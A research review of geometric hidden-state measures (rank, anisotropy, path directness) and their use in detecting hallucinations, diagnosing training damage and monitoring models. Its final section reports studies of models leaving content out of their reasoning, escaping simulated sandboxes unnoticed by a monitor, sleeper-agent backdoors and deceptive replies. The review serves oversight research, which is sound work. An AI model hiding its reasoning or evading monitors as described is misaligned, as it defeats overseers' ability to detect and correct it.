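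They recommend unevenness of bending as a steadier measure. In programming, its corrected correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and close to zero for baselines, so the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems. But the median for reasoning models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, and the −0.02 appears to come from comparing texts of similar length. That comparison assumes the least about how length affects the measure, so its result is a reason for caution.

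Controlling for text length weakens the correlation with difficulty even more for measures of dimension. For reasoning models in programming, the correlation went from −0.41 to +0.03 for TwoNN, and from +0.65 to +0.18 for the number of directions needed to cover 90% of a path's variance. Masoomi and colleagues used a similar count to tell easy problems from hard ones, and this result suggests that much of their success came from differences in solution length.

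Even a perfect correction for length would compare hard problems that have unusually short solutions with easy problems that have unusually long ones. A model that writes a lot about an easy problem may be checking the same step repeatedly, which would bring the path of its hidden states back to where it had been. The paths for hard problems would then look straighter by comparison, even though difficulty had not straightened them.

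Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether the model's own representation of difficulty drives the effect. In one reasoning model, they removed three directions from the hidden states, after which a linear probe could barely predict difficulty. The corrected correlation stayed at 0.483. But directness depends on distances across all 3,584 coordinates, and removing three directions hardly changes those, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. They also added a multiple of the difficulty direction to every hidden state during reasoning and found no consistent effect. However, adding the same vector to every point moves the whole path without changing its shape at that layer, so directness could change only if the model then wrote something different.

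### When length is itself the signal

Controlling for length can also remove too much. A model may write more because a problem is hard or because its confidence is low, and either may also change its hidden states. Suppose, as an extreme case, that length measures difficulty exactly and that a geometric score equals difficulty plus random noise. Subtracting what length predicts leaves only the noise, so the controlled AUROC is 0.5 even though the score tracks difficulty. A low controlled AUROC therefore does not prove that a score is unrelated to difficulty or confidence.

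Length is often a very good predictor. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length across eight models on MATH-500. Length worked as well for models without reasoning training as for those with it, which suggests that the signal requires only a task where lengths vary widely. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a predictor based only on length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, question type, and case type raised it to 0.858.

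Someone who only wants to catch errors has no reason to discard the information in answer length. But counting tokens requires no access to hidden states, so a geometric score is worth computing only if it improves predictions that already use length. The right test is to fit one predictor on length and another on length plus the score, then compare them on new answers. Neither the score's raw AUROC nor its length-controlled AUROC is enough to establish this improvement.

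Length also has weaknesses that a better signal might avoid. In *HalluCXR*, length had an AUROC of 0.449 on narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers are short. When *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* applied length predictors to a benchmark they were not fitted on, their AUROCs fell by 0.079 to 0.220, more than those of any other signal it measured.

A claim about a model's internal state needs stronger evidence than a claim about prediction. If a score measures confidence, it should differ between confident and unconfident answers of the same length and stay the same when only the length changes. Matching answers by length tests the first requirement but not the second, because long and short answers also differ in content.

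*U-Space* (2026) tests the second requirement. In its four benchmarks, the median length of wrong reasoning traces is 1.33 to 4.79 times that of right ones. To separate length from uncertainty, the paper keeps the question and answer fixed and lengthens the reasoning with text that should not change how certain the model is. Some uncertainty estimates still rise and others fall, which *U-Space* attributes to the different ways they combine values across tokens. A sum can grow with every token added, while an average can be diluted. Repeating the experiment with effective rank, the LLM-Check hidden score and directness would show how much each one changes when only the length does.

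## Which errors the scores detect, and whether they transfer across subjects

LLM-Check's hidden score keeps part of its signal after length control, but this result doesn't show which kind of error produces it. An answer can be false, hesitant, off topic, self-contradictory or unfinished, and most datasets mix these faults. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues varied them one at a time in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025).

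### Five faults in templated answers

Yeats and colleagues wrote 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications, 70 dates of historical events and 80 counts of how often a word appears in a list. Each reply repeats the question, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then damaged the replies in five ways, each at up to three levels of severity. The severest versions are:

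- Incorrectness: the number is wrong, by 100 to 999 in arithmetic, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.
- Under-confidence: the word "not" comes before the number. (The milder versions use "probably" and "maybe".)
- Irrelevance: the prompt asks a question from a different subject.
- Incoherence: the reply appears four times, with wrong and inconsistent numbers until the last.
- Incompleteness: the reply stops after 70% of its length.

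Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed these texts rather than generating its own. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing damaged replies from correct ones, first in arithmetic alone and then in a mixture of all three subjects.

| Fault | Hidden score, arithmetic | Hidden score, pooled | Matrix entropy, arithmetic | Matrix entropy, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
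| Under-confidence | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Irrelevance | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Incoherence | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Incompleteness | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Yeats and colleagues report each figure for the best of the 32 layers, which they picked using the same labels they tested the score on. Figures slightly above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence that a score detects errors. A working detector would also need a layer fixed in advance, but the best layer varies. For wrong numbers, the hidden score does best at layer 30 in arithmetic and layer 16 in history.

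High values of the hidden score are supposed to indicate errors. Its AUROC of 0.03 for incoherence means that nearly all the self-contradictory replies score lower than the correct ones, so a threshold that detects wrong numbers would miss them. Matrix entropy perfectly separates the self-contradictory replies from the correct ones but misses most of the unfinished replies.

### Length and repetition

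The incoherence condition makes the text much longer and the incompleteness condition makes it shorter, so neither isolates the fault it is named after. Cutting 30% from the example above also removes its number.

Repetition alone could explain why the hidden score is so low for incoherent replies. The score rises with the volume that the token vectors span, and a reply that appears four times fills the text with near-duplicate vectors, which span almost none. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, the determinant in the score's formula is 1 − c², so the score is 0 if they are perpendicular and ½ log 0.0199, or −1.96, if their cosine is 0.99.

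The same mechanism may explain why irrelevant replies are detected well. A correct text contains its question twice, once in the prompt and once in the reply. An irrelevant one contains two different questions, so fewer of its tokens repeat and its volume is larger. The hidden score separates the pooled irrelevant replies best at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. This is better explained by a difference in wording than by the model detecting irrelevance.

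Matrix entropy needs a different explanation, because adding exact copies of a set of vectors multiplies every squared singular value by the same number and leaves the entropy unchanged. But the first token's vector is very long, and extra tokens reduce its share of the total squared length. Entropy should therefore rise when the text gets longer and fall when it gets shorter, as it does here.

A simple control would be to repeat the correct reply four times without any contradiction. If the scores moved as far as they do for the incoherent replies, they would be responding to repetition or length. Yeats and colleagues do not report this test.

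In the under-confidence condition, "The answer is not 2438" is a confident false statement, so the figures in the table provide little evidence about hesitation. Yeats and colleagues' plots, which include "probably" and "maybe", show only a weak relation between the scores and verbal confidence. Verbal confidence also differs from the model's own confidence, which the template does not vary.

Incorrectness is the best controlled of the five conditions, since only the number changes and the length stays almost constant. The 0.92 in arithmetic is therefore good evidence that both scores respond to something besides length. They may simply be responding to how unexpected the number is. The model's output probabilities would measure this directly, but the study doesn't compare the scores with them.

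### Why pooling subjects hides the errors

For badly wrong numbers, the hidden score's AUROC is 0.92 in arithmetic, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but only 0.57 when the subjects are pooled. The pooled figure is well below the average of the three because each subject has its own typical score. Suppose right and wrong answers score 10 and 11 in arithmetic, 20 and 21 in history, and 30 and 31 in counting. The wrong answer scores higher within every subject, so each subject's AUROC is 1. Pooling adds six pairs in which the wrong and right answers come from different subjects, and the wrong answer scores higher in only three of them. Together with the three pairs within subjects, that makes six of nine, for a pooled AUROC of 0.67.

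More generally, if there are k subjects of equal size whose scores do not overlap, and the average AUROC within a subject is A, then

pooled AUROC = A/k + ½ (1 − 1/k)

Within subjects, the hidden score averages 0.71 and matrix entropy averages 0.67. From these averages the formula gives 0.57 and 0.56, which match the reported figures. The match is partly luck, because the averages use a different layer for each subject. Still, it suggests that these scores are close to chance at comparing answers from different subjects.

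LLM-Check's attention score, which measures how much each token attends to itself, varies less between subjects. Its AUROC for badly wrong numbers is 0.86 in arithmetic, 0.75 in history, 0.65 in counting and 0.60 when the subjects are pooled.

Pooling questions from different subjects can make a detector look better than it is. Yeats and colleagues used equal shares of right and wrong answers in every subject, but in practice error rates differ between subjects. *HalluScan* (2026) reports that small models hallucinated on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and on 2.5% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. In an equal mixture of the two, a score that only reflected which set a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.95, even though it could not separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. Pooling has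 a smaller effect in *Grounding Probes* (2026), where a linear probe's AUROC is 0.859 averaged over tasks and 0.894 when the tasks are pooled. A pooled AUROC is hard to interpret without the AUROC for each subject.

### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

Yeats and colleagues' repair removes the subject's typical score by comparing each answer with near copies. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the reply, run the model on all six altered texts, and compute

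normalised score = (f − μ) / s

where f is the original score, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered scores. A right answer should score below its altered versions, which are all wrong. A wrong answer should look much like the others. For example, if the altered versions average 11 in arithmetic and 21 in history, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, then right answers scoring 10 and 20 both get a normalised score of −2.

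On the pooled subjects, this raised the AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score. The hidden states therefore contained information about correctness, but differences between texts had obscured it.

However, the test favours the method because the alterations are about as large as the errors. In counting, the smallest errors are all off by one, so the six altered versions of each of these wrong answers include the right answer. This lowers the average that the wrong answer is compared with and makes the wrong answer stand out. The plotted scores also separate larger errors, whose altered versions cannot include the right answer, so this effect does not fully explain the separation.

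The repair requires the exact location of the answer in the text and a sensible set of alternatives. Both are easy to get when the answer is a number in a template. Yeats and colleagues suggest that a second language model could locate the answer in ordinary text. Finding alternatives is harder. A question about who wrote a novel needs other plausible authors, and a paragraph of medical advice has no obvious set of close variants. If the alternatives were absurd, even a wrong answer would score better than they did. Once someone has a list of alternatives, the model's own probability for each is an obvious measure to use instead of the geometric score.

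### Trained detectors on new subjects

Detectors that learn from labelled answers also lose much of their accuracy when the subject changes. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026, *When Answers Stray from Questions*) tested SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states, on biomedical questions in four models. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 after training on biomedical questions, but 0.55 to 0.64 after training on general knowledge.

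Their remedy resembles the one for templated numbers but needs no altered texts. They take the last-token vectors of the question and the answer, q and a, and remove the part of the answer that points along the question:

v = a − (a · q / ‖q‖²) q

A detector trained on v from general-knowledge questions reached 0.72 to 0.78 on the biomedical questions. Yao and colleagues found that the shift between the two sets of questions lies mostly along the direction they removed. But in the two largest models, a detector given only the question reached 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for v. Much of what transfers may therefore be information about how hard a question is, rather than about whether a particular answer is wrong.

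*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how detectors trained on one of six datasets perform on the other five. Three standard trained detectors averaged 0.52 to 0.58. Eigenscore, which needs no training, averaged 0.65 to 0.70, and perplexity averaged 0.60 to 0.64. Detectors that use individual MLP units instead of whole hidden states transfer no better. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports an average of 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains such as law, finance and code. Label-free scores have an advantage here because they can't overfit to a training subject, although a threshold set for one subject can fail on another.

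### Transfer between languages

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested a change of language separately from a change of questions. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic set. For six models, they measured how much each token's hidden state and attention change between layers, added features of the output probabilities, and trained a small neural network on all of these. The table gives AUROCs across the six models.

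| Trained on | Tested on | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.44–0.66 |
| HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 0.65–0.79 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.43–0.78 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.44–0.74 |
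| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.55–0.86 |
| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

Changing the language hurt detection more than changing the questions did. Alansari and colleagues had rescaled every feature separately for each language, which removes differences in typical values, so the remaining loss suggests that the pattern separating right from wrong answers differs between languages. In Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC fell to 0.43 and 0.44 between languages, so the detector tended to flag right answers rather than wrong ones. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic.

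The HalluScore results are much less certain than the others. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that only about 9 of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers were right, and about 12 of Aya's. An AUROC based on so few right answers can vary a lot by chance, so the apparent gain from training on Arabic TruthfulQA may not be real.

### Errors that resemble recall

Templates and transfer tests don't separate two causes of natural errors. A model may answer without information because it has learned nothing about a subject, or it may have learned a lot about the subject but retrieve the wrong association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second, a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

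They separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Using the subject's Wikipedia page views, which involve no hidden states, gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48, respectively.

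The shape of the across-text cloud follows the same division. At layer 25, the average cosine was about 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Anisotropy here separates recall from guessing rather than true answers from false ones. Some of this overlap comes from how the errors were sorted, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by a strong dependence on the subject. But the result matters in practice, since these errors are more common for well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most.

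In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to detect such errors by removing the keyword in the question that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers, then checking whether the model switches. This method reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the model had the necessary knowledge. Like the repair for templated numbers, it compares a text with an altered version instead of relying on one absolute score.

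### The strongest influence on each score

In the templated texts, the hidden score depends most on how much a text's tokens repeat one another, then on the text's subject, and third on whether the answer is right. The effect of correctness is clear only when near copies are compared. Matrix entropy depends most on the amount of text. The attention score depends less on subject, but it also falls when the reply repeats itself and rises when the reply stops early, which would be expected if each token divides its attention among more tokens in a longer text. These rankings come from a single model and short numerical answers, so they may not hold for long prose.

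Probes on the last token respond most to whether the model is using knowledge of the subject, so they are useful for detecting guesses about obscure people and places but much less useful for detecting confident mistakes about famous ones.

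## Whether rank and anisotropy show how good or how damaged a model is

Researchers also use rank and anisotropy to judge whole models. They usually claim that a good model spreads its hidden states over many directions, so a falling rank or rising anisotropy is a sign that training is going wrong.

### Origins in image models

The claim that rank shows how good a model is comes from work on image models that learn without labels. Many are trained to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. A model can partly meet this goal by using only a few of the available directions, and the training loss may not reveal this. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 such models, trained by five methods, on 11 datasets. Among models trained by the same method, those with higher rank, as measured by RankMe, generally classified images better. Choosing training settings by RankMe worked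 almost as well as choosing them with labels. They described high rank as necessary for good performance but not sufficient. On a dataset of cars, for example, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank.

Such a check is less necessary for language models, because their loss (average surprisal) would be very high if their hidden states became identical. *Diff-eRank* (2024), an early proposal to grade language models by rank, compares a model's hidden states before and after training. The score rises with model size in the OPT family, but so does the improvement in loss, so this result does not show that rank provides information that loss does not.

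### The late decline of small Pythia models

The best-known evidence from language models concerns the smaller Pythia models, which get worse late in training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) calls this decline saturation. Pythia-160M answered 79.6% of a set of science questions correctly at its best checkpoint (a copy saved during training) but 73.4% at the end. Around the time of the decline, last-layer hidden states abruptly became highly anisotropic in the models with up to 160 million parameters. The singular values of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each token, had been growing more even, but then one suddenly became much larger than the rest.

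Godey and colleagues blame the small size of the hidden states. With hidden states of d numbers, the table of scores for all contexts and tokens has a rank of at most d, and natural language seems to need a much higher rank. To test this, they froze several pretrained models and trained new unembedding matrices of limited rank on their hidden states. Whatever the model's size, predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, which is more than the 768 numbers in a Pythia-160M hidden state.

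Even if this explanation is right, the rank gave no early warning. The matrix's singular values were growing more even, so its RankMe rose until shortly before performance declined, then fell at about the same time as performance.

The decline recurs in other training runs. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models with different random seeds. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. But all these runs used the same training recipe, so the recipe could be the cause.

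### Low rank without decline

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training a 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, another open model family. It matched Pythia-14M except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as the RankMe of its unembedding matrix fell sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo-style model. A second OLMo-style model, trained with a much smaller batch size (the number of texts per training step), ended with a far lower rank, but its loss did not rise.

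Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause saturation. The second model was trained on only 8 billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, but its batches were small, so it trained for about 122,000 steps, close to Pythia's 143,000. Its rank fell gradually, so the experiment doesn't show whether an abrupt fall is a bad sign.

### Rank and performance in 108 models

For their main study, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the batch size, learning rate, number of training tokens and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero). Most of their analysis concerns the unembedding matrix, which consists of weights, not hidden states. They also measured the last-layer hidden states of final tokens, but not those of earlier layers.

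The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and loss on text similar to the training data. A negative correlation means higher values of the measure go with better predictions.

| Correction | RankMe, unembedding matrix | Average cosine, unembedding matrix | RankMe, hidden states | Average cosine, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model size and token budget, linear | −0.21 | 0.23 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
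| Model size and token budget, scaling law | −0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.03 |

Before correction, models with a higher-rank unembedding matrix predict text better, but models with higher-rank hidden states predict it worse. No correlation in the last row is statistically significant. The corrections in the two middle rows should remove the same influences, so the large gap between their results suggests that one of them fits badly. Adding the hidden states' RankMe to a prediction from model size, compute and token count explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

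Training settings explain much of the raw correlation for the unembedding matrix:

- Larger batches raised its rank, but loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes.
- Weaker weight decay lowered its rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weak decay.
- Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised its rank and made the loss worse.
- Training on more tokens went with higher rank and lower loss. However, the larger token budgets also used larger batches, which could account for the higher rank.

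Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, common tokens dominate the updates and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions.

These corrections cannot rule out a causal role for rank. If batch size affects loss partly by changing the rank, correcting for batch size hides that effect. The results do show that rank adds little information for someone who already knows how a model was trained.

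The measures did no better on other tasks. A higher average cosine of the original hidden states correlated with more loss on the original kind of text after fine-tuning on Python code (0.27 after correction), but with less after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages (−0.27). Low rank was more informative about the effect of quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some of the smallest models had very low rank and good loss before quantisation but became much worse after it.

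The link between the unembedding matrix's rank and loss may be stronger in larger models. When Kulkarni and colleagues analysed each model size separately, the corrected correlation was 0.02 for the smallest models and a statistically significant −0.48 for the largest. The trend is uncertain because there were only 18 models per size, but it is a reason not to assume that the negative result holds for models thousands of times larger.

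### Changing the geometry on purpose

Experiments that change the geometry directly give better evidence about cause. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to the claim in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. They found that the token vectors of a text tend to point in increasingly similar directions from layer to layer in small models, and that this happens less in larger models. Adding a penalty for small angles between token vectors throughout pretraining raised a small model's average score on ten tasks by 1.17 points.

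Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the opposite when they fine-tuned three models on nine tasks. Spreading the variance less evenly across directions improved most results, and spreading it more evenly harmed nearly all of them. Both findings can be true because the interventions differ. Liu and colleagues changed the angles between uncentred vectors, which depend heavily on the vectors' shared mean, while Rudman and Eickhoff changed how variance is distributed around that mean.

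A hard limit on rank does harm. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the maximum rank of the unembedding matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest limit needed only a sixteenth of the training to reach the final loss of the model with the lowest. The matrix also carries the error signal back to the rest of the model, and a lower limit lets less of that signal through. But the experiment doesn't show that a low measured rank is a sign of damage, because a hard limit removes directions entirely, while a matrix with low RankMe may still have all its directions, with some of them weak.

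### Rank also falls in models that are improving

Rank both rises and falls even in successful training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effective rank of last-token hidden states in Pythia and OLMo models with up to 12 billion parameters. (The paper calls its measure RankMe but computes it from eigenvalues, so this report calls it effective rank.) It fell at the start of training, rose two- to threefold, then fell again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the second fall, so treating falling rank as a sign of damage would have raised a false alarm.

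In an 8-billion-parameter model, later fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences raised the rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. The lower-rank model produced by reinforcement learning solved more of a set of competition maths problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a narrower range of solutions.

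### Damage that raises the rank

Some damage lowers the rank. In *Force without transmission* (2026), the hidden states of 12- and 24-layer networks collapsed so far that the networks predicted text about as badly as a model that uses only the frequency of each token. None of eight collapses reversed in 4,000 further steps, and extra training objectives that acted on the hidden states did not reverse them either. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), retraining a language model on numerical time series cut its effective rank on text from about 165 to 25, and its text predictions got worse.

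Wang shows that other damage raises it. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, in four ways with three random seeds each. Every measurement used the last layer's token vectors from the same 256 held-out texts, with the vectors scaled to equal length so that massive activations could not dominate.

| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank | RankMe (centred) |
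|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| Eight examples, repeated | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |
| Learning rate 15 times too high | 3.15 | 183 | Lower than normal |
| One type of question only | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |

Repeating eight examples made the loss 75% worse. In terms of perplexity, the model went from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens to choosing among 84. Yet its effective rank nearly doubled, so by the usual interpretation the worst model would look the healthiest. The leading direction's share of the variance fell from 13% to 9% while the total variance rose. Wang does not explain why overfitting has this effect. (Training on one type of question did too little harm to count as damage.)

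With the high learning rate, effective rank rose slightly, but within the variation between seeds, while centred RankMe clearly fell. In a second set of runs, centred RankMe fell in all three seeds, but uncentred RankMe rose in two of them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that damage always lowers rank or always raises it.

Average cosine was the only measure that changed consistently. It fell in all three altered regimes, so the damaged models were less anisotropic than the healthy ones.

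### Testing rank as an alarm

Wang also tested an alarm that could respond to changes in either direction. He trained a healthy model for 300 steps with each of three seeds, then split each run into four branches of 600 steps. One branch continued normally, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, one used the high learning rate, and one switched to school-level maths problems with a moderately high learning rate. Every ten steps, Wang computed five measures, including centred RankMe, effective rank and average cosine.

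For each measure, the test expresses the latest value as z, its distance from the healthy average in standard deviations, and updates a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

A second total uses −z to detect falls. The alarm goes off when any of the ten totals passes its threshold. Small fluctuations cancel out, but a lasting shift accumulates. If a measure stays 2 standard deviations above average, its total grows by 1.5 with each measurement and passes a threshold of 12 at the ninth.

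The thresholds came only from the healthy branches of two seeds and were tested on the third seed's branches. Repeating this with each seed as the test seed gave nine tests on damaged branches and three on healthy ones. The competing alarm went off when held-out loss rose more than 3 standard deviations above its healthy average.

The geometric alarm detected the damage in all nine cases, within 10 to 60 steps. It was earlier than the loss in only one case, by a single measurement, at the same time in two, and later in six. An alarm triggered only by falls in centred RankMe never detected the repeated examples.

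The geometric alarm also sounded in all three healthy branches, after 60, 450 and 460 steps, while the loss alarm sounded in none. The false alarms occurred because healthy runs differ from one another by more than each varies over time. One seed's centred RankMe was about 814.2, against 812.9 and 813.1 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. That gap of about 2.4 standard deviations adds roughly 1.9 to the alarm's total at every measurement, so even a high threshold only delays the false alarm. Comparing each run with its own value at the split removed one of the three false alarms, but Wang tried this only after seeing the results.

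Two healthy runs are also too few to set reliable thresholds. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, each of the ten totals would need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, which two runs cannot establish.

Measuring loss on ordinary held-out text requires no human labels, because the next token is the label, so geometry has no advantage there. The loss was also very stable here, which made it hard for geometric measures to do better. The comparison might be closer for damage that doesn't show up in the held-out text, but Wang did not test such a case.

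*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) reports that a different index, based on how the cloud of points is connected, gives warning before accuracy drops during fine-tuning. Wang objects that the evidence shows how the index changes over time but doesn't provide a calibrated rule for when to stop training. The index would need the same test on held-out healthy runs.

### What the direction of change reveals

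Geometry can still help identify the kind of damage, which is hard to tell from a rise in loss alone. In Wang's runs, centred RankMe rose when the model overfitted to repeated examples and fell at first under the other two kinds of damage. If loss and rank rise together, that would be a reason to check the training data for duplicates.

The direction of the change does not separate the other two causes, and it can reverse over time. In the branches trained on maths, centred RankMe fell early in two of the three seeds, but by the end it was 3 to 4 points above its starting value in all three. These models also got better at maths and worse at the original instructions. The alarm detected the change, but someone would still have to decide whether the gain in maths was worth the loss on the original instructions.

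These results come from one small model and three seeds, and only one kind of damage clearly raised the rank. Before relying on the same directions of change in another model, a researcher would have to damage copies of it in known ways and record how each measure changes.

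## Which measures are reliable enough for oversight

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseers typically use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

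The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

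In a third test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs.)

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers also expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. They found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down.

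Overseers have a reason to examine hidden states if more of the reasoning happens only there. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Five tests for a measure

An overseer could reasonably ask five things of any measure computed from hidden states:

1. Other researchers can reproduce its definition, including the layer, the tokens and any centring. Squaring the singular values or not can change a rank more than a hundredfold.
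2. Its sign is stable, so that a high value means the same thing in every model and dataset.
3. It still works when the texts being compared have the same length and subject.
4. It adds something to cheap baselines, namely loss, output probabilities, text length and a second model that reads the text.
5. Its rate of false alarms is known from unseen data, with the threshold fixed in advance.

The last test matters because harmful behaviour is usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the detector will raise 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones in 100,000 cases.

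### The case for monitoring geometry

*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) makes the most direct argument for geometric monitoring. Researchers at Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, and detected them with linear probes more than 99% of the time. They warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour. Manson argues that naturally arising deception may leave no such signal, and that nobody has a good set of labelled examples to train a probe on.

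A geometric measure does not need such examples. Manson also argues that sophisticated reasoning requires the hidden states to move and turn, so a model could not easily hide that reasoning.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that reads text and images, on racist replies to questions about photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in the hidden states behind the harmful answers, so Gulati and Raval suggest that developers could detect a loss of alignment by monitoring those directions.

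That figure describes the fine-tuned model's hidden states, not their differences from the original model's. A large shared mean or an outlier dimension could make the hidden states of harmless answers equally low-dimensional. Without the same figure for harmless answers, the low dimension is weak evidence about misalignment.

### Curved Inference II

Manson's experiment used two small, unmodified models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, not the sleeper agents that the paper's subtitle refers to. It tested them on five prompts, in each of which a user asks whether the assistant should disclose a recommendation it made earlier. The prompts differ in the private thoughts and earlier statement they attribute to the assistant, which range from honest disclosure to active concealment. Each model wrote 100 replies to each prompt, for a total of 1,000.

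Three other language models read the visible replies. They labelled each one as high, medium or low in transparency, and as explanatory, evasive or manipulative. Manson then compared these labels with a measure called semantic surface area:

A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γκᵢ)

The sum is over the steps a hidden state takes through the model, one for each attention block and one for each MLP. Sᵢ is the length of step i, measured by how much the step changes the scores of the possible next tokens. κᵢ is the curvature of the path at that step, and γ is a weight, set to 1.

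Explanatory replies generally had a larger surface area than evasive ones. For the prompt designed to produce deception, LLaMA's average surface area was 1,276 for 40 replies of low transparency, 2,971 for five of medium transparency and 2,396 for two of high transparency. These figures include only replies on which all three labelling models agreed. When the label came from a majority of the models instead, the differences in LLaMA were statistically significant for all five prompts, and most were highly significant.

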